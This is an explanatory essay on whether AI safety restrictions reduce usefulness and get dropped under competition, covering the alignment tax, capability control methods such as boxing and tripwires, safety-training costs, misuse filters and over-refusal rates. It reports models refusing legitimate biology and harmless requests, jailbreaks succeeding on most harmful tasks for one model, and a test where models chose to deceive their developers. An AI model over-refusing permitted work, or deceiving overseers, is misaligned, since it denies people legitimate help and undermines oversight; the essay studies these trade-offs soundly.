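# Do safety restrictions make AI less useful, and do developers drop them as a result?

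## The argument that restrictions cost usefulness and are then dropped

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) restrict it for safety. For example, a chatbot may decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, a program that can operate a computer may stop to ask before deleting files, and a company may hold back a finished model for some weeks while its staff run more tests. A restriction, or limit, is any safety measure that stops an AI system, its users or its developer from doing something they otherwise could.

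A common argument holds that safety restrictions on AI will not last, because the more a developer restricts a system, the less useful it becomes, and competition pushes developers to relax the restrictions. People who make this argument often add that society accepted cars even though everyone knew they killed people. "Useful" here means valuable to the person or firm using the system, and does not account for harm to anyone else.

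Written out in full, the argument is a chain of five steps:

1. A restriction removes options.
2. Some of those options were valuable.
3. Users notice the loss and prefer a rival with fewer restrictions.
4. The developer loses money or position.
5. The developer relaxes the restriction.

Each step of this argument can fail even if the others hold. Almost no paying customer wants a recipe for nerve agent, so banning such recipes removes little value. Customers who do lose something may never find out, since a person who doesn't know the subject can't tell a cautious answer from a complete one. Customers who notice may stay anyway, because the rival has the same limit or because moving their work is a nuisance. Instead of dropping the restriction, a developer that is losing customers can cut its price, ask the government to restrict its rivals too, or rebuild a crude filter so that it blocks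 fewer harmless requests and as many dangerous ones as before. Outsiders can mistake this last change for a retreat from safety, even though the protection is the same.

A restriction removes options by definition, so only the other four steps are in doubt. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 41%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why someone who finds every step plausible should still hesitate to accept the conclusion.

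### Limits on use and limits on pace

Developers restrict AI in several ways, which limit different users in different ways. In training, a developer can reward a model for declining certain requests, so that the tendency to refuse becomes part of the model. It can also add a misuse filter, a separate program often called a classifier, which reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Engineers can adjust or remove this filter without retraining the model. Permissions matter most for agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little or no human input. They determine which files, accounts and commands an agent can use and when it must wait for a person's approval. A usage policy is a written rule that forbids customers from using the system for certain purposes, and it works only to the extent that customers obey it or the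 company checks that they do.

Refusals, filters, permissions and usage policies are limits on use, which restrict what a released system will do. A developer that postpones a training run or withholds a finished model puts a limit on its own pace instead.

The five steps work differently for limits on use and limits on pace. A customer runs into a limit on use in the middle of a task and can try the same request on a competitor's product a minute later. Customers notice a limit on pace, if at all, only when a rival's newer model does the job better. The developer notices sooner, because it loses sales and a lead it may not get back. A company can also loosen a filter in an afternoon, but it cannot recover a quarter lost to a delay. So a survey showing that refusals annoy people is little evidence of whether companies can afford to delay a model, and a company's decision to delay one doesn't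 show that its customers will put up with refusals.

Even people who favor limiting the pace of AI development acknowledge the drawbacks. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls such limits "capability restraint" and supports serious effort toward them. It also accepts that the trade-offs can make the available forms of restraint a bad choice overall, even when AI still poses a significant risk.

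### From capability control to the alignment tax

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the drawbacks of restricting AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. He divided the ways a developer could keep such a machine from doing harm into two kinds. According to a summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), "capability control" limits what the machine can do, while "motivation selection" shapes the goals it pursues.

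Capability control makes an AI less useful. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on capability control, describes the methods. "Boxing" limits the machine's contact with the outside world, but the machine has to interact with the world to be useful, and small channels are hard to close. "Stunting" lowers the machine's abilities or withholds information from it, but it is hard to stunt a machine enough to remove the danger and still have one worth running. The other methods reduce usefulness less. A developer can arrange the machine's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating, or set tripwires, hidden tests that lead to a shutdown if the machine crosses some boundary. The loss also depends on the job, since isolation takes little away from a system that only answers questions but a great deal from one that is supposed to act.

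The same guide gives the competitive half of the argument, which is that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a powerful AI. Some unconstrained AI will overtake the controlled one as soon as somebody else is less careful. But the guide immediately adds that a controlled AI might turn out almost as useful as an uncontrolled one with the right goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. This is a fair doubt about the claim that restrictions make AI less useful.

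This cost later became known as the alignment tax, or safety tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. An aligned system is, roughly, one that tries to do what people want. The cost may be developers' time, computing power or lost performance as well as money. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularized the term.

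The LessWrong entry describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as any other, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With a maximal tax, an aligned system loses all of its performance, and the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. According to the entry, the actual tax is probably somewhere in between. The entry's definition also covers both lost performance and lost time, which the argument about competition has to separate because customers experience limits on use as lost performance, whereas lost time comes from limits on the pace of development.

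Christiano used the term "alignment tax" more narrowly than it is used now. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, separated the question of whether a system is trying to do what people want from the question of how well it does it. A reader's summary under Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* points out that the tax applies only to alignment. It covers what is given up to make a system have the right aims. A filter that blocks a student's chemistry question also makes the system less useful, but that loss falls outside Christiano's term because the filter does not change the system's aims.

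Christiano distinguished between paying the alignment tax and reducing it. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* explains that paying it can mean persuading individual developers to accept the loss or helping groups of them to coordinate. Reducing it means favoring kinds of AI that are easier to align, or making existing kinds easier to align. Either response would block a step in the argument. With a lower tax, a restriction takes away less value, and a developer willing to pay the tax keeps the restriction despite the loss.

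Christiano's essay *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, published on the website Arbital, tries to quantify how much efficiency AI systems could give up for safety in a competitive world. It calls a system efficient if it is as cheap and effective as any other that could do the task, and measures its safety by the share of its output that the user keeps, with the rest going to ends the user did not choose. The user therefore gets efficiency multiplied by safety. A perfectly safe system at 90% efficiency leaves its user with 90% of the possible output, while a fully efficient rival that diverts 5% leaves 95%. A user who cares only about returns will choose the rival.

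Resources invested in the more productive, unsafe systems grow faster than the rest, so the advantage compounds over time. Christiano estimated that a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply the investors' share of influence 30 to 1,000 times in a decade. At that rate, even a handful of defectors could gain a large share of influence. He thought society probably could not handle a tenfold gap between safe and unsafe systems. He saw a good chance that it could handle a 10% gap, partly because researchers prefer to work on projects they see as good for people, which puts unsafe projects at a slight disadvantage.

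These are one researcher's judgments about a future economy, and the unsafe systems in the model divert resources from their owners, which is very different from a chatbot that refuses fewer requests. The general point still applies. Competition puts more pressure on some safety taxes than on others, and a small one may survive with goodwill and light regulation. Christiano was blunter about large ones. A commenter in the 2019 forum thread *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk* quoted a passage in which he wrote that "you can't unilaterally use uncompetitive alignment techniques" and that global coordination would be necessary.

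### The constrained maximum

Underneath the claim that restrictions cost usefulness lies a small piece of mathematics. Suppose a user gives a system a task. Let A be the set of everything the system could do in response, and let u(a) be the value to the user of an action a. A restriction leaves a smaller set R, and every action in R is also in A. Then

max u(a) over R ≤ max u(a) over A.

The best action in R is also in A, so the best action in A is at least as useful. The difference between the two is the usefulness lost to the restriction on that task, and it is zero exactly when R contains an action as good as the best in A.

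A limit can therefore never raise the maximum of a fixed goal, and it leaves the maximum unchanged if the best option is still allowed. The inequality gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Someone fixing a spreadsheet loses nothing to a ban on weapons advice, while a toxicologist may lose a good deal, so the average loss across all users can be tiny even if a few people bear nearly all of it.

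Ideally, a developer would draw R to exclude only harmful actions, but harmful and harmless requests can look the same. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), a paper on conflicts between safety goals, cites work by Wolf and colleagues on models that cannot tell a strategic attacker from an ordinary user. Any rule that stops the attacker also stops an ordinary user who sends the same words. The paper also cites Glukhov and colleagues on attackers who infer the information they want from a model's answers instead of attacking it directly with a prompt. Defenses against these attackers make the model safer but somewhat less useful.

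Researchers disagree about whether making AI safer must reduce its performance. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, lists this question as unsettled. It cites Constitutional AI, a training method that can improve both at once, but also cites several papers for the view that safety may require a significant sacrifice of performance. The survey also raises the question of whether the trade-off is different for agents than for assistants that only answer.

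*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) leaves open whether performance and safety conflict by making the strength of the conflict a parameter, θ. In its model, a firm divides its resources between the two, and a 1% rise in performance cuts the safety that the same spending buys by about θ%. A large θ means a large safety tax. At zero there is no conflict, and when θ is negative, better performance increases the safety that the same spending buys. The constrained-maximum inequality doesn't rule out a negative θ, because it compares two sets of actions at one moment, with the system's abilities fixed, while a firm's research changes which actions are in those sets.

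### Who bears the loss

The inequality also assumes that the system finds the best action and that u covers everything the user cares about. If either assumption is false, a limit can make a product better.

Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new server. With no restrictions, it works without stopping, which is worth 100 to the company, but there is a 10% chance that it destroys records worth 200. The expected value is 100 − 0.1 × 200, or 80. If the agent must ask permission before it deletes anything, the work is slower but is worth 90 with certainty.

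If the records belong to the company, the limit improves the product. An agent built to finish fast would have delivered 80 on average, and the restricted one delivers 90. This does not contradict the inequality, because once u includes the risk, the best action in the larger set is the permitted one, and the unrestricted agent was not choosing it. A customer who understands the risk will prefer the restricted product and may pay extra for it.

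A customer who underestimates the risk may buy the unrestricted agent. The two agents break even at a 5% chance of loss. A manager who believes the chance is 1% expects 98 from the unrestricted agent and 90 from the restricted one, and therefore buys the unrestricted agent. If the true chance is above 5%, that choice does worse on average. A few wrecked databases, or a decent independent test, would correct such estimates and move these customers back toward the restricted agent.

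If the records instead belong to a stranger whom neither the developer nor the user has to compensate, the company compares 100 with 90 and prefers the unrestricted agent. It gains 10 and the stranger loses an expected 20, so together they are worse off by 10. Nobody has made a mistake this time, and telling the company more about the risk changes nothing, because the loss falls on the stranger. The argument about competition is most convincing for this kind of external harm, meaning harm to people other than the developer and the user. Customers have no selfish reason to prefer the limit, and a developer who keeps it gives them a less useful agent in order to protect someone else.

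Almost everyone exposed to the gravest risks is outside the developer's business. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) argues that safety from human extinction is a common good. Everyone benefits from it regardless of who pays, so a developer lacks a proper incentive to invest enough in it. Krueger adds that this safety is expensive, giving the example of keeping a human in the loop, which gets very hard and very costly.

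Timing makes this worse. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* observes that precautions can seem worthwhile afterward, when a company is dealing with bad publicity. Beforehand, the more obvious concerns are that a faster rival will get there first and that the precautions may be unnecessary.

In *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who went on to direct frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued that where safety and performance trade off, intense competition pushes decision-makers to cut corners on safety. He said the same of any other value that trades off against performance, such as privacy or relative equality. Dafoe also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that whole societies face this pressure, because once one group takes up an advantageous technology, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to that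 group.

A critic of the 2020 essay objected that competition often makes products safer. People pay more for safe cars and safe baby products, so companies advertise their safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* gives the similar example of self-driving vehicles, which consumers are unlikely to buy unless they perform well and are safe. The critic thought competition would still erode the safety of AI, but only because an unsafe AI harms third parties.

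Dafoe answered by defining safety as that of the developer, and perhaps of the world, rather than that of a customer choosing a product. An agent needs some safety to perform well. One that destroys its owner's records is a bad agent, and whoever sells it will lose business to competitors. Dafoe proposed to exclude this kind of safety and use the word only for the neglected part that performance doesn't require. Dafoe also didn't accept that the problem is limited to third parties, since a competitor may knowingly run a greater risk to itself in order to keep up, a possibility that formal models of racing explore.

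Defining "safety" as only the part that performance does not require answers the car-buyer objection. But it also makes it nearly true by definition that competition for performance neglects safety, and the claim no longer indicates how much safety is at stake. That depends on how large this part is. In the server example, it is zero when the company owns the records and an expected loss of 20 when a stranger owns them.

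## What safety training costs a model in ability

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it worse at mathematics. This loss of skill is separate from the refusals themselves, and it can worsen the model's answers to questions that nobody considers dangerous.

### Why safety training disturbs other skills

A language model generates text using billions of numbers called weights. The same weights that help it refuse a request for a bomb recipe also help it solve equations. Each training step adjusts the weights to improve the model's answers to the current examples. If those examples are all refusals, a step can make the model worse at algebra, and nothing in the examples will correct the damage.

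The wording of the examples adds to the damage. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form of training, a developer gives the model answers to imitate. People or other models usually wrote these answers, so they differ from what the model would have written. Learning to imitate them changes how the model writes and reasons in general, as well as what it refuses.

### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

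InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls this loss an alignment tax. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI had about 40 contractors write sample answers and rank answers from the model. It trained a second model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by scores, to train GPT-3 to give answers that the second model rated highly.

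They reduced it by mixing in text from GPT-3's original training. At each step they calculated one update that raised the ratings and another that made the original text more likely, and applied the two together. These are the scores of the largest model when each prompt included a few solved examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | After human feedback | With original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
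| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in the original training text worked less well on some tests without solved examples. On DROP, the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and the mixing raised it only to 15.2. Penalizing the model for drifting from the original was a simpler remedy, but it failed on a small version even at 100 times the usual strength.

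On prompts from OpenAI's customers, contractors still preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many weights as GPT-3. Mixing in the original training text hardly changed their preferences, so they apparently didn't notice the loss that the tests had measured. One reason may be that the tests covered little of what customers did. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

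Ouyang and colleagues linked the tax to competition, warning that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." But InstructGPT is weak evidence about restrictions, because OpenAI did not train it to refuse. During training, the contractors put helpfulness above harmlessness, and the finished model usually followed harmful instructions too. The tax came mostly from making the model do what customers asked, so customers had good reason to accept it.

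### Reasoning models that learn to refuse

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested training that did aim at refusal. They used reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They fine-tuned their main model, s1.1-32B, which has 32 billion weights, in five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses.

Huang and colleagues compared two sets of responses. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every chain of thought is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, which another group built, a different reasoning model thinks at length about each request before responding. Huang's team then measured average accuracy on three math and science tests, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

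Before safety training, s1.1-32B scored 63.4% on reasoning and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of the harmful questions. Training with DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8% but also cut the reasoning score to 32.5%, below the 40.8% scored by the ordinary model from which s1.1-32B was built. A likely explanation is that DirectRefusal's thousand one-sentence chains of thought trained the model to stop reasoning through problems. Training with SafeChain instead left the reasoning score at 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the questions.

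The loss from SafeChain is less certain. One of the three tests, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so the drop there from 40% to 30% amounts to three problems. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests.

A larger loss of accuracy did not always make a model safer. On another model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 49.5% to 41.4%, while the share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a third, a model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it lowered accuracy by only one point, but the share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspected that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses, so they resembled what this model would have written.

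Training a model to reason can do similar damage to its safety. The ordinary model behind s1.1-32B gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time, and reasoning training raised this to 60.4%. Both results are what one would expect if any narrow training disturbs whatever it leaves out.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats some loss of ability as inevitable when developers fine-tune a model on safety data. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a newer remedy, allows that the loss could be zero and leaves its size to be determined by experiment. In experiments, the size of the loss has depended heavily on the method.

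### Keeping safety updates away from other skills

Researchers have tried to lower the tax both by writing better safety examples and by changing the training itself. One group, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, restrict the direction in which weights can move. Their method has four steps:

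1. They run the original model on 1,000 general examples from common sense, mathematics and code, and record the inputs to each layer of the model. If W is a layer's table of weights and K is the table of recorded inputs, the layer's output is WK.
2. They find the changes to W that leave this output alone. A change Δ does so when ΔK = 0, because then (W + Δ)K = WK. Such changes lie in what mathematicians call the null space of K.
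3. They begin reinforcement learning for safety. The model writes several answers to a request, a separate program scores how safe they are, and the scores yield an update that makes the safer answers more likely.
4. Before applying the update, they remove the part that would change WK.

Suppose a layer had only two weights, and the general examples used only the first. If safety training would add 3 to the first weight and 4 to the second, the method would drop the 3 and keep the 4, so the layer's output on the general examples would stay the same. On a dangerous request that used both weights equally, the output would still shift by 4, instead of 7. Niu and colleagues prove that, for a small enough step, the remaining update does not work against the safety goal.

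The researchers tested the method on two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 7.5% to 0.2% for Meta's Llama 3 and from 13.8% to 0.5% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose by about one point for Llama and stayed almost level for Qwen. When they instead trained Llama directly on examples of safe and unsafe answers, its mathematics score fell from 75.4% to 62.6%. With the new method, however, Llama lost about three points on a test of following instructions.

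The protection is also only approximate, because real models have almost no directions that general examples leave entirely unused. Niu and colleagues therefore treat rarely used directions as free. When they recorded more general examples, fewer free directions remained, so the model kept more of its ability but became less safe. The trade-off remains, though it is much smaller. Their main tests also don't measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, so the model could have become less useful in that way.

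### Training a model on its own answers

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the loss in ability to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample answers. They compared a model with a copy instructed to be safe. The two differed most in about the first ten tokens of an answer, especially at openings such as "Sure" and "Here" that commit the model to helping. Supervised fine-tuning gives every token of a sample answer equal weight, so most of its effect is on text that has little to do with the decision to refuse.

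Their method uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and trains the original, called the student. The researchers try 30 safety instructions on the teacher and keep the one that most often turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. The student then answers harmful requests without seeing the instruction. At each token, the teacher uses the instruction and the student's answer so far to compute its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Training changes almost nothing where the probabilities are already close. For harmless requests, the teacher gets an instruction to be helpful instead. The student needs no instruction after training.

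The table gives the results for five small reasoning models, in percent. The ability score is an average over mathematics, science and coding tests.

| Model, with weights in billions | Harmful answers | Ability score | Harmless prompts refused after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 | 65.9 → 15.4 | 51.7 → 48.0 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 | 49.2 → 3.9 | 71.4 → 72.0 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 | 27.3 → 1.9 | 84.0 → 86.6 | 6.2 |
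| R1-Distill, 1.5 | 73.3 → 32.3 | 61.2 → 60.9 | 6.3 |
| R1-Distill, 8 | 54.8 → 8.8 | 73.0 → 71.8 | 4.1 |

The two larger Qwen models' average scores rose, but only because their coding scores did. Both did slightly worse on all three mathematics and science tests. Some of the harm from training had also shifted from reasoning to over-refusal. All five models had refused under 2% of harmless prompts before training, and all refused more afterward. The 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model went from refusing none of the harmless prompts in one test set to refusing 21%.

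Even so, Fu and colleagues found that their method did better than fine-tuning each model on fixed answers it had written to requests from the same source. Their method scored about three points higher on ability on average, and higher on a combined measure of safety and over-refusal for every model. Safety data again made a model less safe when they tried SafeChain, which raised harmful answers from 27% to 34% on the largest Qwen model.

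Determined attackers could still get their models to do harmful tasks. In tests of the largest Qwen model with a collection of jailbreaks, prompts that people have written to get around safety training, at least one attempt succeeded for 62% of the harmful tasks. The training that caused the small loss of ability shown in the table therefore gave only partial protection, and stronger protection might reduce ability more.

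### How the cost differs between languages

Average scores on English tests can hide which users lose the most from safety training. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with altered copies of themselves in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Each copy's weights had been edited to remove the internal pattern that triggers refusals. The researchers gave both versions harmless requests that look dangerous, and another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which answer was more helpful. Their "safety cost" is how often the altered copy won.

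Safety training reduced the ability of Google's Gemma 3 by an average of 19.3 percentage points more in the other five languages than in English, and that of Qwen2.5 by 10.9 points more. Llama 3.3 had almost no gap, and Qwen3 lost about 10 points less outside English. The abstract's claim that non-English users "consistently" lose more therefore holds for only two of the four models. The researchers attribute the Qwen3 result to safety training that fails to take effect outside English, but their own figures give this limited support. On a set of harmful requests, the trained Qwen3 gave unsafe answers at most about 10% of the time in every language, compared with 75% or more for the altered copy.

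The term "safety cost" is also misleading, because the judge usually found the safety-trained version more helpful. Gemma's altered copy won only about 18% of the time in English and 37% in the other languages. A rate of 50% would mean no overall preference. The low rates may be partly because editing the weights had damaged the copy, which also did worse on ordinary tests. The study is better evidence of a difference between languages than of a net loss in helpfulness from safety training.

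That difference arises mostly on borderline requests, which the model may or may not answer. On ordinary requests, the gap shrank to 6.2 points for Gemma and vanished for Qwen2.5. Refusals explained much of the gap on the hardest prompts. On the other prompts, both versions usually answered, and the judge's most common reason for preferring an answer was that it was more practical or more complete.

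Yoon and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a small Qwen3 model on data that differed only in 20,000 examples, which were English safety data for one copy and ordinary instructions for the other. The model without safety data won 58% of the comparisons in English but only about 42% in the other languages. This time safety training hurt English speakers, presumably because the safety data was in English.

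### Can safety and ability rise together?

The Shanghai AI Laboratory reports in *SafeWork-R1* (2025) that its model of that name improved on its starting point, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, by an average of 46.54% on safety tests and 13.45% on seven tests of general ability. The laboratory presents this as evidence that safety and ability can "coevolve."

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of safety training. The laboratory first taught the model to reason in long chains of thought, then used reinforcement learning to reward knowledge and general ability alongside safety. Reasoning training alone can raise scores substantially. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, it raised the average from 40.8% to 63.4% before any safety training. Safety training could therefore have lowered SafeWork-R1's scores and still left them higher than the original model's. Testing this would require comparing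 SafeWork-R1 with a model that had the same training without the safety part. That is also the comparison that matters for competition. A customer who replaces the old model gets one that is both safer and more capable, but a rival could copy the reasoning training and leave out the safety training.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, changing only what the training text contained about AI. For one model, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. Given a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers, this model chose the harmful one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the added documents. On topics the documents had not covered, the rates were 6% and 40%. Most of the difference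 remained after both models received the same later training in helpfulness and safety.

Safety training lowered average performance on seven ability tests by at most 4 percentage points. This loss is small compared with the large change in the answers, but it means the study does not show safety and ability rising together. The measure of safety is also narrow, since choosing the better of two written options is easier than behaving well over a long task.

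### The tax on commercial models

Apart from InstructGPT, these experiments used open models with fewer than 80 billion weights, and most relied on public safety datasets. They don't measure how much ability the leading commercial models lose to safety training. That loss could be smaller, because a large developer can mix safety examples with other training and redo a training run that damages a skill, whereas Huang and colleagues trained on 1,000 safety examples and nothing else. They caution that their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, which large developers use widely. The loss could also be larger, because a commercial model has to withstand more kinds of misuse and more persistent attackers than an academic test includes.

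Outsiders cannot measure how much ability a commercial model loses to safety training, because they would need a version of it that differs only in that training. Developers do make "helpful-only" versions, but Yoon and colleagues point out that these are not released to the public and may still have had some safety training. Editing the refusals out of a model requires its weights, which the developers of closed models also withhold. Even if the loss of ability were known, it would not show how many customers a company loses, since its rivals' models may have lost as much.

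## Refusals, misuse filters and how users respond

Users are more likely to notice a refusal than a drop of a few points in a model's score on a mathematics test. Some refusals come from the model and others from a misuse filter, which can stop a request before the model answers it or cut the answer off partway. Both can block harmless requests, and a filter that is right more than 99% of the time may still block far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

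### The arithmetic of a misuse filter

A typical filter scores each request on how dangerous it looks and blocks those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests (false positives).

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest.

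| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | 4,995 |
| Let through | 50 | 994,005 |

About 84% of the requests that this filter blocks are harmless. It rarely blocks a harmless request, but there are 999 harmless requests for every harmful one, so it blocks more harmless requests than the total number of harmful ones.

More generally, let p be the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f its false-positive rate. Then

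harmless share of blocked requests = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + tp].

The harmless share of blocked requests approaches 100% as p falls toward zero, however large t is, unless the filter makes no false positives. If the false-positive rate is cut to 0.05%, the filter blocks about 500 harmless requests, and about two-thirds of the requests it blocks are misuse. But if only 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, the same filter would block 95 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, and the harmless share would be back at 84%.

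Lowering a filter's threshold can block many more harmless requests. Suppose a developer receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and lowers the threshold to catch 99% of the harmful ones instead of 95%. If the false-positive rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, the filter stops 40 more harmful requests and 14,985 more harmless ones, or about 375 harmless requests for each extra harmful one. That isn't worthwhile if the harm is a rude poem, but it may be if the harm is a biological weapon. Even then, the people who sent the harmless requests get very little of the benefit themselves, so they have reason to prefer a rival with a higher threshold.

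### What Anthropic's filters cost

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on how many harmless requests its filters refuse and how much computing power they use. It trained these filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, on artificial examples generated from a list of rules about what Claude may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

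Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype of its misuse filter refused many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. The version that followed raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%, compared with the unfiltered model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor that adds only about 1% to computing use and refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

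Much of the saving comes from checking requests in two stages. A small program called a probe checks every exchange, using calculations that Claude already makes while writing an answer, so it needs almost no extra computing power. If the probe flags an exchange, a larger classifier reads the request and answer together before the system decides whether to block. A false alarm from the probe therefore uses a little more computing power but doesn't by itself cause a refusal. For example, if the probe wrongly flagged 5% of harmless exchanges and the larger classifier cleared 99% of those, users would see refusals on only 0.05% of harmless exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper on the successor, reports that the new system uses a fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier that reads every exchange.

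The filters hinder specialists much more than the average user. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the original research paper, reports that the 2025 filters wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so some of the mistakes happened because the filters were too weak at chemistry to tell an advanced question from a dangerous one.

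A developer that can make a filter this much cheaper has less reason to remove it. Even so, in November 2026 Anthropic paused general release of its most advanced new models until its filters improved.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers measure over-refusal with sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Current models refuse so few requests in the older sets that those sets no longer distinguish well between models, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026). On a harder set, OR-Bench-Hard, a filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Because the filter accounted for about three-quarters of the prompts blocked or refused, Anthropic could change most of this result without retraining the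 model.

OR-Bench-Hard consists of prompts selected to provoke mistaken refusals, so it provides little information about everyday use. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of add-on safety filters, describes the benchmark as "a worst case and never a deployment rate."

Rates on more ordinary requests are much lower. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested the open model Beam and two others on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested two OpenAI models on material from Wikipedia between July and September 2025. The table also includes a specialist task from *BioFirewall* (2026), in which three Claude models screened biological sequences for hazards.

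| Material | Model | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat prompts | Beam | 2.3% |
| Ordinary chat prompts | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2.7% |
| Ordinary chat prompts | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.3% |
| Wikipedia material | GPT-5 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia material | GPT-4.1 | 3.9% |
| Harmless biological sequences | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% |
| Harmless biological sequences | Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% |
| Harmless biological sequences | Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% |

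Some of the WildChat prompts may be harmful, so not all of those refusals are mistakes.

Among the Claude models, Haiku 4.5 inconvenienced users least, but it refused none of the toxins. Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and Opus 4.8 refused 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sonnet 5 refused harmless sequences nearly six times as often as Opus 4.8. Its extra caution seems to have inconvenienced users considerably while adding little protection.

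Refusal rates varied even more widely in *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of prompts about biological research, some of them risky. Amazon's Nova Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Meta's Llama 3.3 each refused 0.6% of the prompts, while Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts that researchers had written as legitimate requests. GPT-5.5 refused a larger share of the legitimate prompts (57.9%) than of the borderline ones (51.9%).

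Competing AI models don't all have the same limits in biology, and a biologist who gets a refusal from one can often get an answer from another.

### Partial answers and vetted users

In August 2025 OpenAI described "safe completions," a way to replace many refusals with partial answers. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to either answer or decline a request, which often means guessing what the user intends. A worried parent and a poisoner might both ask which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. A model trained for safe completions could name the products to keep apart and explain what to do after breathing the gas, but leave out quantities and ways to make more of it.

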